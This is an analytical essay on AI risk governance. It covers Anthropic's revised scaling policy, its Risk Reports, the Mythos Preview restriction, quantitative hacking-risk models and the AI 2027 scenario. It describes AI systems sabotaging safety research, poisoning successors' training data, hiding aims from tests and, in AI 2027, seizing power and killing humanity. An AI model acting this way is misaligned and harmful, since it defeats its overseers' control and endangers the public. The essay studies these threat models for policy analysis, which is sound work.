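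A threat model cannot close this gap alone. Researchers can use it to decide which measurements are worth making, but someone still has to make them. For the novice with a chatbot, researchers could at least run a trial that imitates the laboratory work with harmless materials. A trial is much harder to design for an AI system that secretly steers the training of its successors, especially if the system can tell when people are testing it.

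Even with good measurements, the decision can still depend on who has to prove what. Suppose the evidence is consistent with any chance of danger from 2 to 20 per cent, and a pause is worthwhile above 12.5 per cent. A company that must pause unless it can show that a pause is unnecessary will pause, while a company with the same threat model and evidence that may continue until somebody shows that a pause is necessary will continue.

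When Anthropic cannot show that a risk is low, its response seems to depend on the cost. In 2025, it faced this uncertainty with Opus 4 and added safeguards at moderate cost. In 2026, it would not promise to pause in response to the same kind of uncertainty. This is consistent with the calculations above, and it also means that a threat model is least likely to change a company's decision when the remedy is most expensive.

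Karnofsky also argues against pausing on political grounds. He expects that a company pausing in the grey zone would look deluded, encourage its competitors and find it harder to get a hearing later. He accepts that pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify them well enough to make a commitment. GovAI, by contrast, thinks a pause would have been credible evidence that Anthropic took the risk seriously, and could have prompted collective action. It thinks that admitting in a document that the risk is unacceptable while defending the release would not have the same effect. Neither prediction has been tested, because no leading company has tried such a pause.

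### What the old promise was worth

Some people who took the promise at face value complain, according to GovAI, that Anthropic made it look more binding than it was, and some now have less faith in the company's other commitments. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. The policy had always contained an exception. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a clearly bad actor was racing towards imminent catastrophe. A footnote in the second version widened this to any case in which a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

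The critics have a better case than the footnote suggests, because a promise like this also affects what other people decide. An engineer choosing an employer, or a legislator deciding whether to leave safety to the companies, has reason to distinguish a firm that will stop from one that will publish an explanation. People who relied on the promise cannot easily undo their choices. One reader who replied to Karnofsky had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, and was sadder that it seemed to be evading responsibility for government regulation. GovAI makes the milder complaint that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, be pushing harder for rules that bind everyone.

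Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's assessment, began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and say why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will copy the looser commitments without the new disclosures, and they list things Anthropic could have promised on its own without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models.

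By the test from decision theory, if Anthropic would never have paused, a result showing that it should pause had no value as a trigger. The promise to pause could still have been useful before then, by making people hurry to build safeguards. Version 3.0 tries to preserve this effect with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which Anthropic grades itself, with no threat of a pause if it fails. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks in the biological and chemical weapons classifiers that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. That is modest evidence that the risk of embarrassment is enough to motivate the work, though Anthropic chose the goals partly because they were achievable.

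### What the Risk Reports have changed

The main replacement for the old rule is the Risk Report, which Anthropic has committed to publish every three to six months. For each danger, the company must give its threat model, the evidence about its models, the safeguards it uses and the risk that remains. It must then explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

The February edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), illustrates this with sabotage. In its threat model, an AI system that does much of a company's technical work tampers with the company's systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen, such as the system doing deliberately poor safety research, planting weaknesses in code for later models to use, or corrupting the data on which the company trains its successors. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 has no consistent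 dangerous aims and could not have hidden such aims well enough to invalidate the tests. It rates the remaining risk as "very low but not negligible". It gives the same rating to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, and rates the risk from novel ones as low with substantial uncertainty.

Anthropic then concludes that its work so far passes a cost-benefit test for society, because it keeps the company in a position to do several useful things. This is the weakest step in the argument. Almost any release would help the company stay near the front of the field, so that benefit cannot help much in deciding between releases.

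Anthropic must follow a stricter procedure if it judges that the risk from AI systems like its own is high, but carries on mainly because its rivals would do so anyway. It must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation, and get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. A dangerous release could still go ahead under the new policy, but more people would have to agree to it and the company would have to publish an explanation.

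No Risk Report is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a release. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reported. It has never stated a rating at which it would hold a model back. The managers in the earlier example knew that their choice changed at 12.5 per cent, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how close "low" is to the rating that would change its decision. The reports' timing also makes them less likely to affect releases, because they are not scheduled around them. The August report described the situation on 15 July, when customers were already using most of the models it covered.

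A possible exception is Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic disclosed in August and has no plans to release. According to figures Zvi quotes, it scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. He suggests that Anthropic might be withholding Model 2 because it is too specialised for customers, too dangerous, or too useful to other AI developers. Only the second explanation would make this a case of a threat model preventing harm from misuse, and Anthropic has not confirmed any of them.

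The reports may have affected decisions other than whether to release a model. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review that models go through before employees use them, and the February edition had no such section. The August edition also has a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of Claude. But a new section shows only that Anthropic described a procedure, which may have already existed or been introduced for some other reason.

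Outsiders have some means of checking the company's reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had much fuller access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But readers cannot see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers.

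### Anthropic declares a threshold crossed

That study was relevant to the threshold that Anthropic had redefined. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. METR published its study on 5 November, and AP (2026) reported its main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the July models had posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study,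 concluded from the published version that Anthropic had crossed it.

On 10 November Anthropic agreed. In an amended prospectus for investors, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it said it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier it had published safety documentation for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

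This is roughly what the argument about incentives predicts. Anthropic reduced the consequences of admitting that it had crossed the threshold, and made the admission within nine months. But one case is weak support, and the prospectus is another possible explanation. A company selling shares can get into legal trouble for hiding a risk from investors. METR's review also suggests that Anthropic could reasonably have made the admission in the summer, when the consequences were already small.

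Admitting a crossing now has few consequences, and the drawback is that the admission seems to have changed little. It did not delay Mythos 5.2. Under the current policy, crossing the threshold means that outsiders must review any heavily redacted Risk Report on such models, and that the promises about competitors apply. Anthropic had already listed the other measures in its plan in February, such as logging all critical AI development and running ambitious security projects, and it had started the security projects by April. When a crossing meant stopping work, Anthropic had a strong reason to doubt that one had happened. That reason is now weaker, but a crossing also requires less of the company. The policy's suggested solution is to have third parties decide whether a developer's case for safety is good enough, which Anthropic can't arrange for the whole industry by itself.

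### A restriction that no rule required

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

The written policy did not require this restraint, since none of its four thresholds covers hacking. Earlier versions had named cyber operations as an ability Anthropic was assessing. GovAI noticed that version 3.0 dropped the reference without explanation, and guessed that the company had come to think hacking was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Six weeks after version 3.0, hacking was the reason for the company's most visible act of restraint.

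The policy permitted the restriction. On 2 April, in version 3.1, Anthropic had made explicit that it could pause whenever it thought appropriate, even if no commitment applied. The policy also called for an analysis whenever a much more capable model changed the assessment in the last Risk Report. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, is such an analysis, but it covers the danger that Mythos Preview might act on aims of its own, and the company restricted the model because of a different threat model.

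The design of Project Glasswing implies that that other threat model concerned attacks on unrepaired software. A system that can turn software flaws into working attacks is most dangerous before the flaws are fixed, so defenders benefit from using it first. Whether that justified holding the model back depends on how much its capabilities had increased.

The best precaution also depends on which skill improved. If a model is mainly better at turning known flaws into attacks, the software's maintainers need faster repairs more than better searches. If it is mainly better at finding flaws, defenders gain most from using it to search before attackers can. Anthropic may have welcomed publicity, but its choice of first users counts somewhat against the suspicion that it invented the danger to make its product look powerful, because those organisations could see for themselves what the model could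 do.

On 9 June, about two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had gone from limiting who could use such a model to limiting what most people could do with it. Having this middle option, like the filter in the managers' example, made the case for keeping everybody else out much weaker. By November Anthropic was selling one underlying model in two forms: a widely available Fable with strong safeguards on hacking and biology, and a Mythos that organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply to use.

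The evidence that a danger changed a release is better here than for any Risk Report. Anthropic had finished Mythos Preview but kept it from most customers, and the reason it gave was the model's hacking ability. It had sold Opus 4.6 to the public two months earlier, so it would probably have sold Mythos Preview too if the new model had been no better at hacking. Nobody outside the company knows how much better a model had to be for Anthropic to withhold it, because Anthropic had not set a threshold beforehand.

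This gives some support to Karnofsky's case for flexible policies. Anthropic responded to a danger that its rule did not cover, and a company that did only what its policy required would have put the model on sale. A sceptic can answer that the same freedom would have allowed Anthropic to release the model without breaking a promise. Commercial cost may explain more than either the rule or its absence. Anthropic accepted two months of limited sales but refused to commit itself to the years of delay that Karnofsky feared under the old policy, which would have been a much larger sacrifice.

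Anthropic revised its policy three more times between late April and July without adding a threshold for hacking, and it still listed the July version as current on 2 December. If its next model is even better at hacking, its executives will again have to decide what to do without a written threshold.

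## Numerical risk models and the charge that they cannot guide decisions

When Anthropic's executives held back Mythos Preview, they had no published estimate of how much harm its hacking skill might do. Four months earlier, researchers at SaferAI had tried to produce such estimates for AI in general. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out their method. They began with hacking because AI was already making it more dangerous and because people can measure the damage in money. They hope the method will also work for biological weapons and loss of control.

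### From a story to a sum

The researchers combined kinds of attacker, target and technique into 560 possible attack scenarios, then chose nine to model. These range from phishing emails sent by amateurs to spying by the most capable states. For each scenario, they estimated how many attackers there are, how often each one attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. They split the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. They made each estimate twice, once for attackers without AI and once for attackers with it.

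The figures below are invented. They describe gangs that break into small firms, lock their files and demand a ransom.

| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance of getting in | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then spreading through the network | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 50% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $500,000 |
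| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $225 million |

The expected damage more than doubles even though no input rises by more than a quarter, because the increases multiply. Mistakes multiply too, so if the experts had set each of the six inputs 25 per cent too high, the final figure would be almost four times too high.

For the figures without AI, the researchers used incident reports and past cases, and had a security expert check them. To test the checking, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three. Nobody has comparable records for attacks with AI, so the researchers relied on two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, and picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. For each task, they asked experts how likely a gang would be to get into the network using an AI system that could reliably solve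 that task but nothing harder. Because the answers are tied to the tasks rather than to a particular AI model, anyone can look up a new model's test results and read off the estimated damage without going back to the experts.

Producing these estimates takes a lot of work. The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. For one ransomware scenario, each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with the lowest and highest plausible values and written reasons. The experts discussed their answers as a group and then estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each told to answer as a security specialist with a different background. One human expert checked the results for implausible figures.

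The researchers combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. The network starts with the test score, which affects the chance of each step, and the steps together affect the damage. If an attack needs every step, the network multiplies their chances. If either of two independent routes would be enough, it adds their chances and subtracts the product, so routes with chances of 30 and 40 per cent give a combined chance of 58 per cent. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage. A company can use the resulting spread of damage figures to estimate both the average annual damage and the chance that it will exceed $1 billion.

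Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, also propose using Bayesian networks to decide when AI makes hacking intolerably dangerous. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses phishing as an example. The researchers favor Bayesian networks because a network can combine test scores, incident reports and expert opinion, and people can update it as evidence comes in.

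### What the hacking models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for amateur phishing. In the simulated experts' assessments, AI was already useful for writing personalised emails and gathering information about victims. The estimated damage was considerably higher still with a hypothetical AI system that could solve all the chosen test tasks.

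In one scenario, an attack on large infrastructure, much depended on one obstacle, the sophisticated exploits the attack required. The simulated experts thought the AI of the time could not give meaningful help with these, but that a system able to solve the hardest test tasks probably could. People defending a power grid could use that judgment to decide which ability to watch for, even if they ignored the damage figure.

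In the two remaining scenarios, spying by top states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the damage, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the researchers' starting ranges. If the range without AI includes a small chance of an enormous loss and the range with AI leaves it out, the average loss falls even if nobody believes the attacks have become less harmful. Murray and colleagues suggest using their results to compare risks and see which way they are moving, rather than as exact figures, but in these two scenarios even the direction may be an artifact of the method.

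The human experts gave much higher figures than the simulated ones in the only scenario that both estimated, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The two groups' estimates of the chance of each step differed by less than 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70 per cent lower. Once these estimates were multiplied together, the groups' results for how much AI increased the damage could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts were not always careful. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting value, and another gave the same answer for every test task.

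Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now, and they list many reasons. Attackers don't publish their failures, so the starting figures are weak. The models leave out entirely new kinds of attack and how defenders might respond. They probably also understate very rare, very large losses.

### How much harm is too much?

A company cannot use even a perfect estimate of damage to decide what to do unless somebody has set a limit on how much damage is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such a limit a risk threshold. It limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, whereas a capability threshold concerns only what a model can do. A risk threshold for hacking might require that a release not raise the chance of a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

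In most industries with risk thresholds, a company compares its risk estimate with the limit before going ahead. Koessler and colleagues think AI risk estimates are too unreliable for that comparison to determine whether a model is released. They recommend that a company first set the tolerable level of harm, then use risk models to work out which capabilities would push a model past that level, and set its capability thresholds accordingly. When a new model is ready, the company mainly checks what the model can do, which is much easier to measure than how much harm it will cause. If risk estimates improve, risk thresholds could play a larger and more direct part in release decisions.

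Suppose a government will tolerate $100 million a year of additional ransomware damage from AI. In a risk model, systems able to solve the first, second, third, fourth and fifth test tasks would add an estimated $15 million, $30 million, $80 million, $125 million and $400 million, respectively. The capability threshold then belongs at the fourth task. It would belong at the first task if the estimates were ten times too low, and above the fifth if they were ten times too high. An error as large as the gap between the human and simulated experts' estimates could cause either shift.

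The proposal doesn't reduce that uncertainty, but it gives companies less reason to skew their estimates. A company that works out its threshold a year in advance doesn't yet know which of its products the threshold will delay. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk thresholds still give companies some reason to produce low estimates. One of their remedies is to have different assessors estimate different steps towards a biological weapon, so that no assessor estimates the whole risk.

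Choosing the tolerable level of risk is also difficult. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference. Governments set those limits for dangers they understand much better than AI.

Shortly before the proposal came out, sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to state the point at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. They could define that point by risk or by capability, and most of the frameworks that followed used capability. When Jackson and colleagues reviewed the thresholds for hacking in January 2026, they found no universally accepted set and judged that companies' thresholds typically had little grounding in specific threat models. Meta was a partial exception because it began with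 outcomes, such as an AI system breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, and worked back to the abilities this would require. Magic, a start-up that makes coding tools, set its threshold at a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert attacker to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure. That threshold is more precise than a phrase like "significantly enhance", but it does not measure the harm that would follow.

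### Extinction is harder to estimate than ransomware

The best-known criticism of such numbers is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that nobody has past cases or a tested theory to work from. They also looked at the reasons forecasters gave in the tournament on extinction, and found speculation that anyone might offer. One forecaster thought AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, and another thought it might go into space for resources and leave people alone.

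Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule imposes an unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens, but almost no penalty for exaggerating a tiny risk. A forecaster who is unsure therefore has good reason to choose the high end of the range.

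Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that policymakers can use the figures even as a rough signal. In their view, experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, and policymakers take only a vague fear from them. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that word.

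These objections weigh heavily against basing a law on an estimate of extinction risk, but much less against the ransomware model. Criminals attack firms every day, so baseline figures exist, even if they are poor. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage by ten and the damage has hardly changed a year later, people can see that the model was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects can be useful to governments. The ransomware model is weakest where it estimates damage from test scores, because nobody has yet checked the experts' answers against what happened. Estimates for loss of control are on weaker ground still, because there is no baseline level of risk without AI to build on.

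### Terrorists who read the plan

The US government has already tried to base decisions on a large numerical model of a catastrophic threat. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 disease agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. DHS meant it to guide spending on defences. Dozens of experts gave probabilities for each choice the terrorists might make, such as the target and the agent, and computer models estimated how many people would fall ill.

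DHS asked the National Research Council, which advised the government on science, to review the work. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical mistakes, needlessly complicated probability models, and far more detail than the data could support. Five members of the committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) summarised the case in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. The epidemic models' output looked precise, but the commentary explains that the models needed inputs that nobody had measured for any disease on the list, even anthrax.

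Their main complaint was that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions like earthquakes or equipment failures. Their example was the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given a small probability to the choice of the World Trade Center and another to the choice of aeroplanes, and multiplying the two would have made the danger look insignificant. The example is not entirely fair, because such a model also adds the probabilities of all the other combinations of target and weapon, and the total may be large even if each combination is unlikely.

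A better argument in the same commentary is that terrorists look at the defences and adapt. Suppose they are equally likely to attack either of two cities, an attack on either would kill 1,000 people, and the government can completely protect one city. In a model with fixed probabilities, this protection halves the expected deaths. But if the terrorists can see which city is protected, they attack the other one, and the money saves nobody. An error like this matters much more than a mistake about the overall level of danger, because it makes a useless option look good.

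DHS (2008) objected strongly in its technical review of the draft report. It said that only one of the alleged errors was real, that this error had not affected the results, and that the department had since corrected it. It also said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered how terrorists think. DHS thought the committee's alternative overcorrected by assuming that terrorists always know which attack would do the most harm, when even the government's own models could not always predict that. It added that a simpler analysis run alongside the main one had confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of its priorities.

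The point about omniscient terrorists is sound. The agreement between the two analyses is weaker evidence, since the same department produced both and could have made the same mistakes in each. The agreement also doesn't help with the two cities, because an analyst can rank today's dangers correctly and still be wrong about what happens after the government spends its money. According to DHS, the draft advised against using the assessment for decisions until the department had fixed it. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, DHS committed to adopting the credible recommendations.

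The hacking models have a similar gap. Murray and colleagues asked their experts how AI would change the number of attackers, but they modeled each of the nine scenarios separately. If an AI company blocked help with phishing and the criminals switched to ransomware, the phishing estimate would fall but the ransomware estimate would stay the same. Adding up the nine estimates would then overstate how much good the company had done.

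### Start with the options

A second National Research Council committee, reviewing the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), made a broader criticism that was not specific to terrorism. Its report, *Science and Decisions* (2009), presents risk assessment as a design problem because the resources for assessing a risk are limited. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Panel Calls for Changes to EPA's Risk Assessments* (2008), the committee wanted the agency to define a clear set of options at the start. It also wanted decision-makers and other stakeholders to help the assessors check that the planned work would address the problem. The committee asked for the best available science rather than perfect science, with the uncertainties presented in a way officials could use.

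By that standard, the ransomware table measures the wrong thing. It shows that AI adds $125 million a year to the damage, while an AI company wants to know what would change if it added a filter. Suppose the filter costs $20 million a year, and most criminals who meet it switch to a rival's model, so the additional damage falls only to $115 million. The filter then costs twice as much as it saves, which can't be seen from the $125 million total. If rivals had similar filters and the damage fell to $50 million, the same filter would be well worth having.

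Murray and colleagues could not have made this comparison with their published models, which assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system. They left out safeguards because determined attackers could still get round them, and they say a factor for safeguards would be easy to add. But safeguards are the main thing an AI company has to decide about. In their present form, the models are more useful for choosing which steps of an attack to defend, or which new tests to build, than for deciding on a release. The 2009 committee would have advised putting the company's options into the models first, even if that meant modelling three scenarios instead of nine.

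### Do rough numbers do any good?

Defenders of rough estimates often reply that even a badly wrong figure can guide a decision if it is far enough from the point where the choice would change. Suppose the $125 million estimate of additional damage in the ransomware example could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, giving a range of $12.5 million to $1.25 billion. A safeguard that would prevent half of the damage would then save between $6.25 million and $625 million. If the safeguard costs $5 million, the company should adopt it without waiting for a better estimate, but at $50 million the estimate is too rough to decide, because the savings could be smaller or larger than the cost.

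The reply therefore holds for precautions that impose little burden but fails for many that impose a large one, which are the ones people argue about. Narayanan and Kapoor accept something close to this when they recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Their test is stricter than it needs to be, because insurance is often worth buying even though the money is wasted if nothing goes wrong.

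The enormous loss from extinction does not put every estimate far from the flipping point when the remedy might also cause extinction. If a pause could let a more reckless developer take the lead, extinction could result from either pausing or not pausing. The decision then depends on which is riskier, and making the loss larger doesn't help anyone find out. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the argument from the size of the loss to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

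Koessler and colleagues offer a different defence. They argue that companies already decide implicitly what level of risk is acceptable every time they release a model, so refusing to estimate the risk leaves an unstated estimate in place. Narayanan and Kapoor are open to the same objection, because they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That claim compares two risks they had just described as impossible to estimate. A reader made the same complaint in a comment on their essay, pointing out that the uncertainty applies to both risks.

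But the unstated estimate may be very vague. In the managers' example, safeguards were worth having above a 12.5 per cent chance of danger. If the managers release the model without them, an observer can infer at most that they think the chance is lower than that. It could be 12 per cent or one in a million. The managers may have had no estimate in mind. In some industries, companies must use the best available technology or get the consent of the people at risk, and a manager can follow either rule without working out a probability.

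Writing down a number helps other people find mistakes. The security expert's risk estimate with AI was a third of his estimate without it, and nobody would have noticed the mistake if he had only called the risk "significant". Whether the number also improves a decision depends on who uses it. A team that argues over each input will probably learn something, while a minister who sees only the total may trust it more than a plain admission that nobody knows.

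### Why aircraft can have a number

Regulators in other industries do make permission depend on numerical risk limits. In the United States, such limits are part of licensing for rocket launches. Koessler and colleagues report that explosive debris, toxic release and blast each used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million. A single limit of one in 10,000 now covers all three together. In British nuclear power, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between such limits, operators in many industries must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. American nuclear regulators use their safety goals less directly, to help judge whether plants need new general requirements. This is closer to what Koessler and colleagues propose for AI.

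The limit for American airliners is stricter. A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. No manufacturer can test an aircraft for that long, but engineers can measure how often each part fails and use those rates to calculate how often the parts would fail together. If an aircraft has three independent systems that can each do the same job, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The calculation depends on knowing how often each part fails and on the systems being independent, since one shared fault could disable all three.

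An AI model has no parts like these. Developers train it instead of assembling it from components they designed, and they cannot predict how it will behave in every situation. Using three copies of the same model to check one another gives much less protection than using three independent systems, because the copies may all fail on the same question. Many AI dangers also involve people who look for weak points, as the terrorists in the bioterrorism model would, which is not true of a pump wearing out.

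Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that none relies on probabilities alone. Each also requires that certain things never happen, whatever the calculated odds. AI developers cannot yet guarantee that their most capable models would meet such requirements, so Touzet and colleagues want more research into systems that engineers can prove are safe.

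Other things AI lacks are organisational. AI companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, but governments hold much of the intelligence about who might attack and where society is vulnerable, so neither can complete a risk model alone. They would also have to agree on which harms count and over what period. A limit on harm within twelve months, for example, would miss a biological weapon that took three years to build.

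## AI 2027: a scenario widely read, and read in opposite ways

SaferAI's researchers modelled nine kinds of hacking separately and put a figure on each step. By contrast, Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, published eight months earlier, joins theft, sabotage, an arms race and human extinction into one story of about 50 pages. Most of its numbers are in side panels and supplements.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its software is improving 1.5 times as fast as it would with human researchers alone. Early in 2027, when AI can do nearly all of the company's coding, China steals the model's weights and is soon only a few months behind. Each generation of AI helps build the next, and getting from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year.

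The AI systems develop aims that nobody intended. Staff find signs that the systems are sabotaging research on controlling them, and an employee resigns and leaks the evidence to the New York Times. A committee of company managers and government officials then votes on whether to slow down.

In the ending that the writers thought more likely, the committee votes to continue. The AI builds successors that share its aims, and people put it to work throughout the company and the government. America and China agree to run a single AI meant to serve both countries, but it serves neither because both countries' systems were already misaligned. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI. America's system turns out to be trustworthy but China's does not, and the two countries again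 make a deal.

The hopeful "slowdown" ending depends on luck. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's five writers, says in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026) that they tried for a while to write a better ending, in which people survive even if two or three months is not enough time to make AI safe. They could not find political assumptions that gave people more time and still seemed realistic. Anyone who took the slowdown ending as a plan would therefore be relying on an outcome that its writers thought humanity only narrowly achieved.

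The team wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, scrapped the first complete version and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

AI 2027 sometimes departs from the most likely next event, because a history without surprises is itself unlikely. If an extraordinary event has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any month, the best guess for each month is that it won't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 52 per cent. As a result of this approach, many of the scenario's details are probably wrong. Lifland recalled giving the particular aims of the AI in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

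The stated goal of AI 2027 was predictive accuracy, and the team asked people to publish their disagreements so that everyone could later see who had been right. But Lifland also told AXRP that they hoped a story would feel more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument. So the team intended conceptual use from the start, which carried the risk that vivid detail would make the events seem more likely than they were.

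### What Vance took from it

The scenario got more attention than the team expected, about as much as Lifland would have predicted for a top-10% outcome. Its best-known reader was Vance, who had not listened to Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). When Douthat asked him about a pause, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. People have since read this answer in two opposite ways.

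The critic se gyges took this as proof that the scenario had failed completely. If it was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, Vance had instead treated a pause as something that might make America lose the race. In se gyges's view, so much of the story is about the threat from a Chinese rival that only readers already worried about AI safety would think safety was its main point.

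Another reader replied that officials in Washington had been competing with China for over a decade and saw every new technology as part of that competition. This reader thought it was an enormous success for a single piece of writing to get such an official to discuss a pause at all and to ask, reasonably, whether China would join.

Each reading depends on a guess about what Vance would have said if he had never read *AI 2027*. He would probably have worried about China anyway, so his worry is poor evidence that the scenario backfired. Nor is his "I don't know" good evidence that it opened his mind, since that is a natural answer to a hard question from a well-informed interviewer. His other statements don't settle the matter. In an interview with the broadcaster Glenn Beck, reported in Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*, he called the race to keep America ahead in AI critical, which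 he could have said after reading the scenario as a warning about China or without having read it at all.

### Why one story supports both racing and pausing

Both readings can be faithful to the plot. *AI 2027* contains two threat models, one in which AI escapes human control and one in which a rival country gets ahead, and the usual remedy for each makes the other worse. Readers have to decide which danger is larger, and they cannot settle that from the story, because the AI's misalignment is an assumption of the scenario.

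Some invented figures show how much depends on that one judgement. Suppose an AI takeover is a loss of 100 and living under China's AI is a loss of 50. If America races, it keeps its lead. If it pauses alone, there is an even chance that China overtakes it, and China's AI is then as likely to take over as America's would have been if America had raced. If China does not overtake, the extra time cuts the risk of a takeover to a fifth of what it would have been in a race. If both countries pause, the risk falls by the same proportion, and neither overtakes the other.

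| Chance that AI built in a race takes over | Expected loss if America races | If America pauses alone | If both countries pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 28.5 | 2 |
| 70% | 70 | 49.5 | 14 |

A reader who thinks the chance is 10 per cent should want to race, and one who thinks it is 70 per cent should want to pause even if China does not. The switch comes at about 38 per cent. Two people could therefore understand the story, accept every step of its logic, and still recommend opposite policies. They would agree that a pause by both countries is better than racing or pausing alone. Vance was right to ask whether China would pause too, because in this example the answer matters more than anything else he could have learned.

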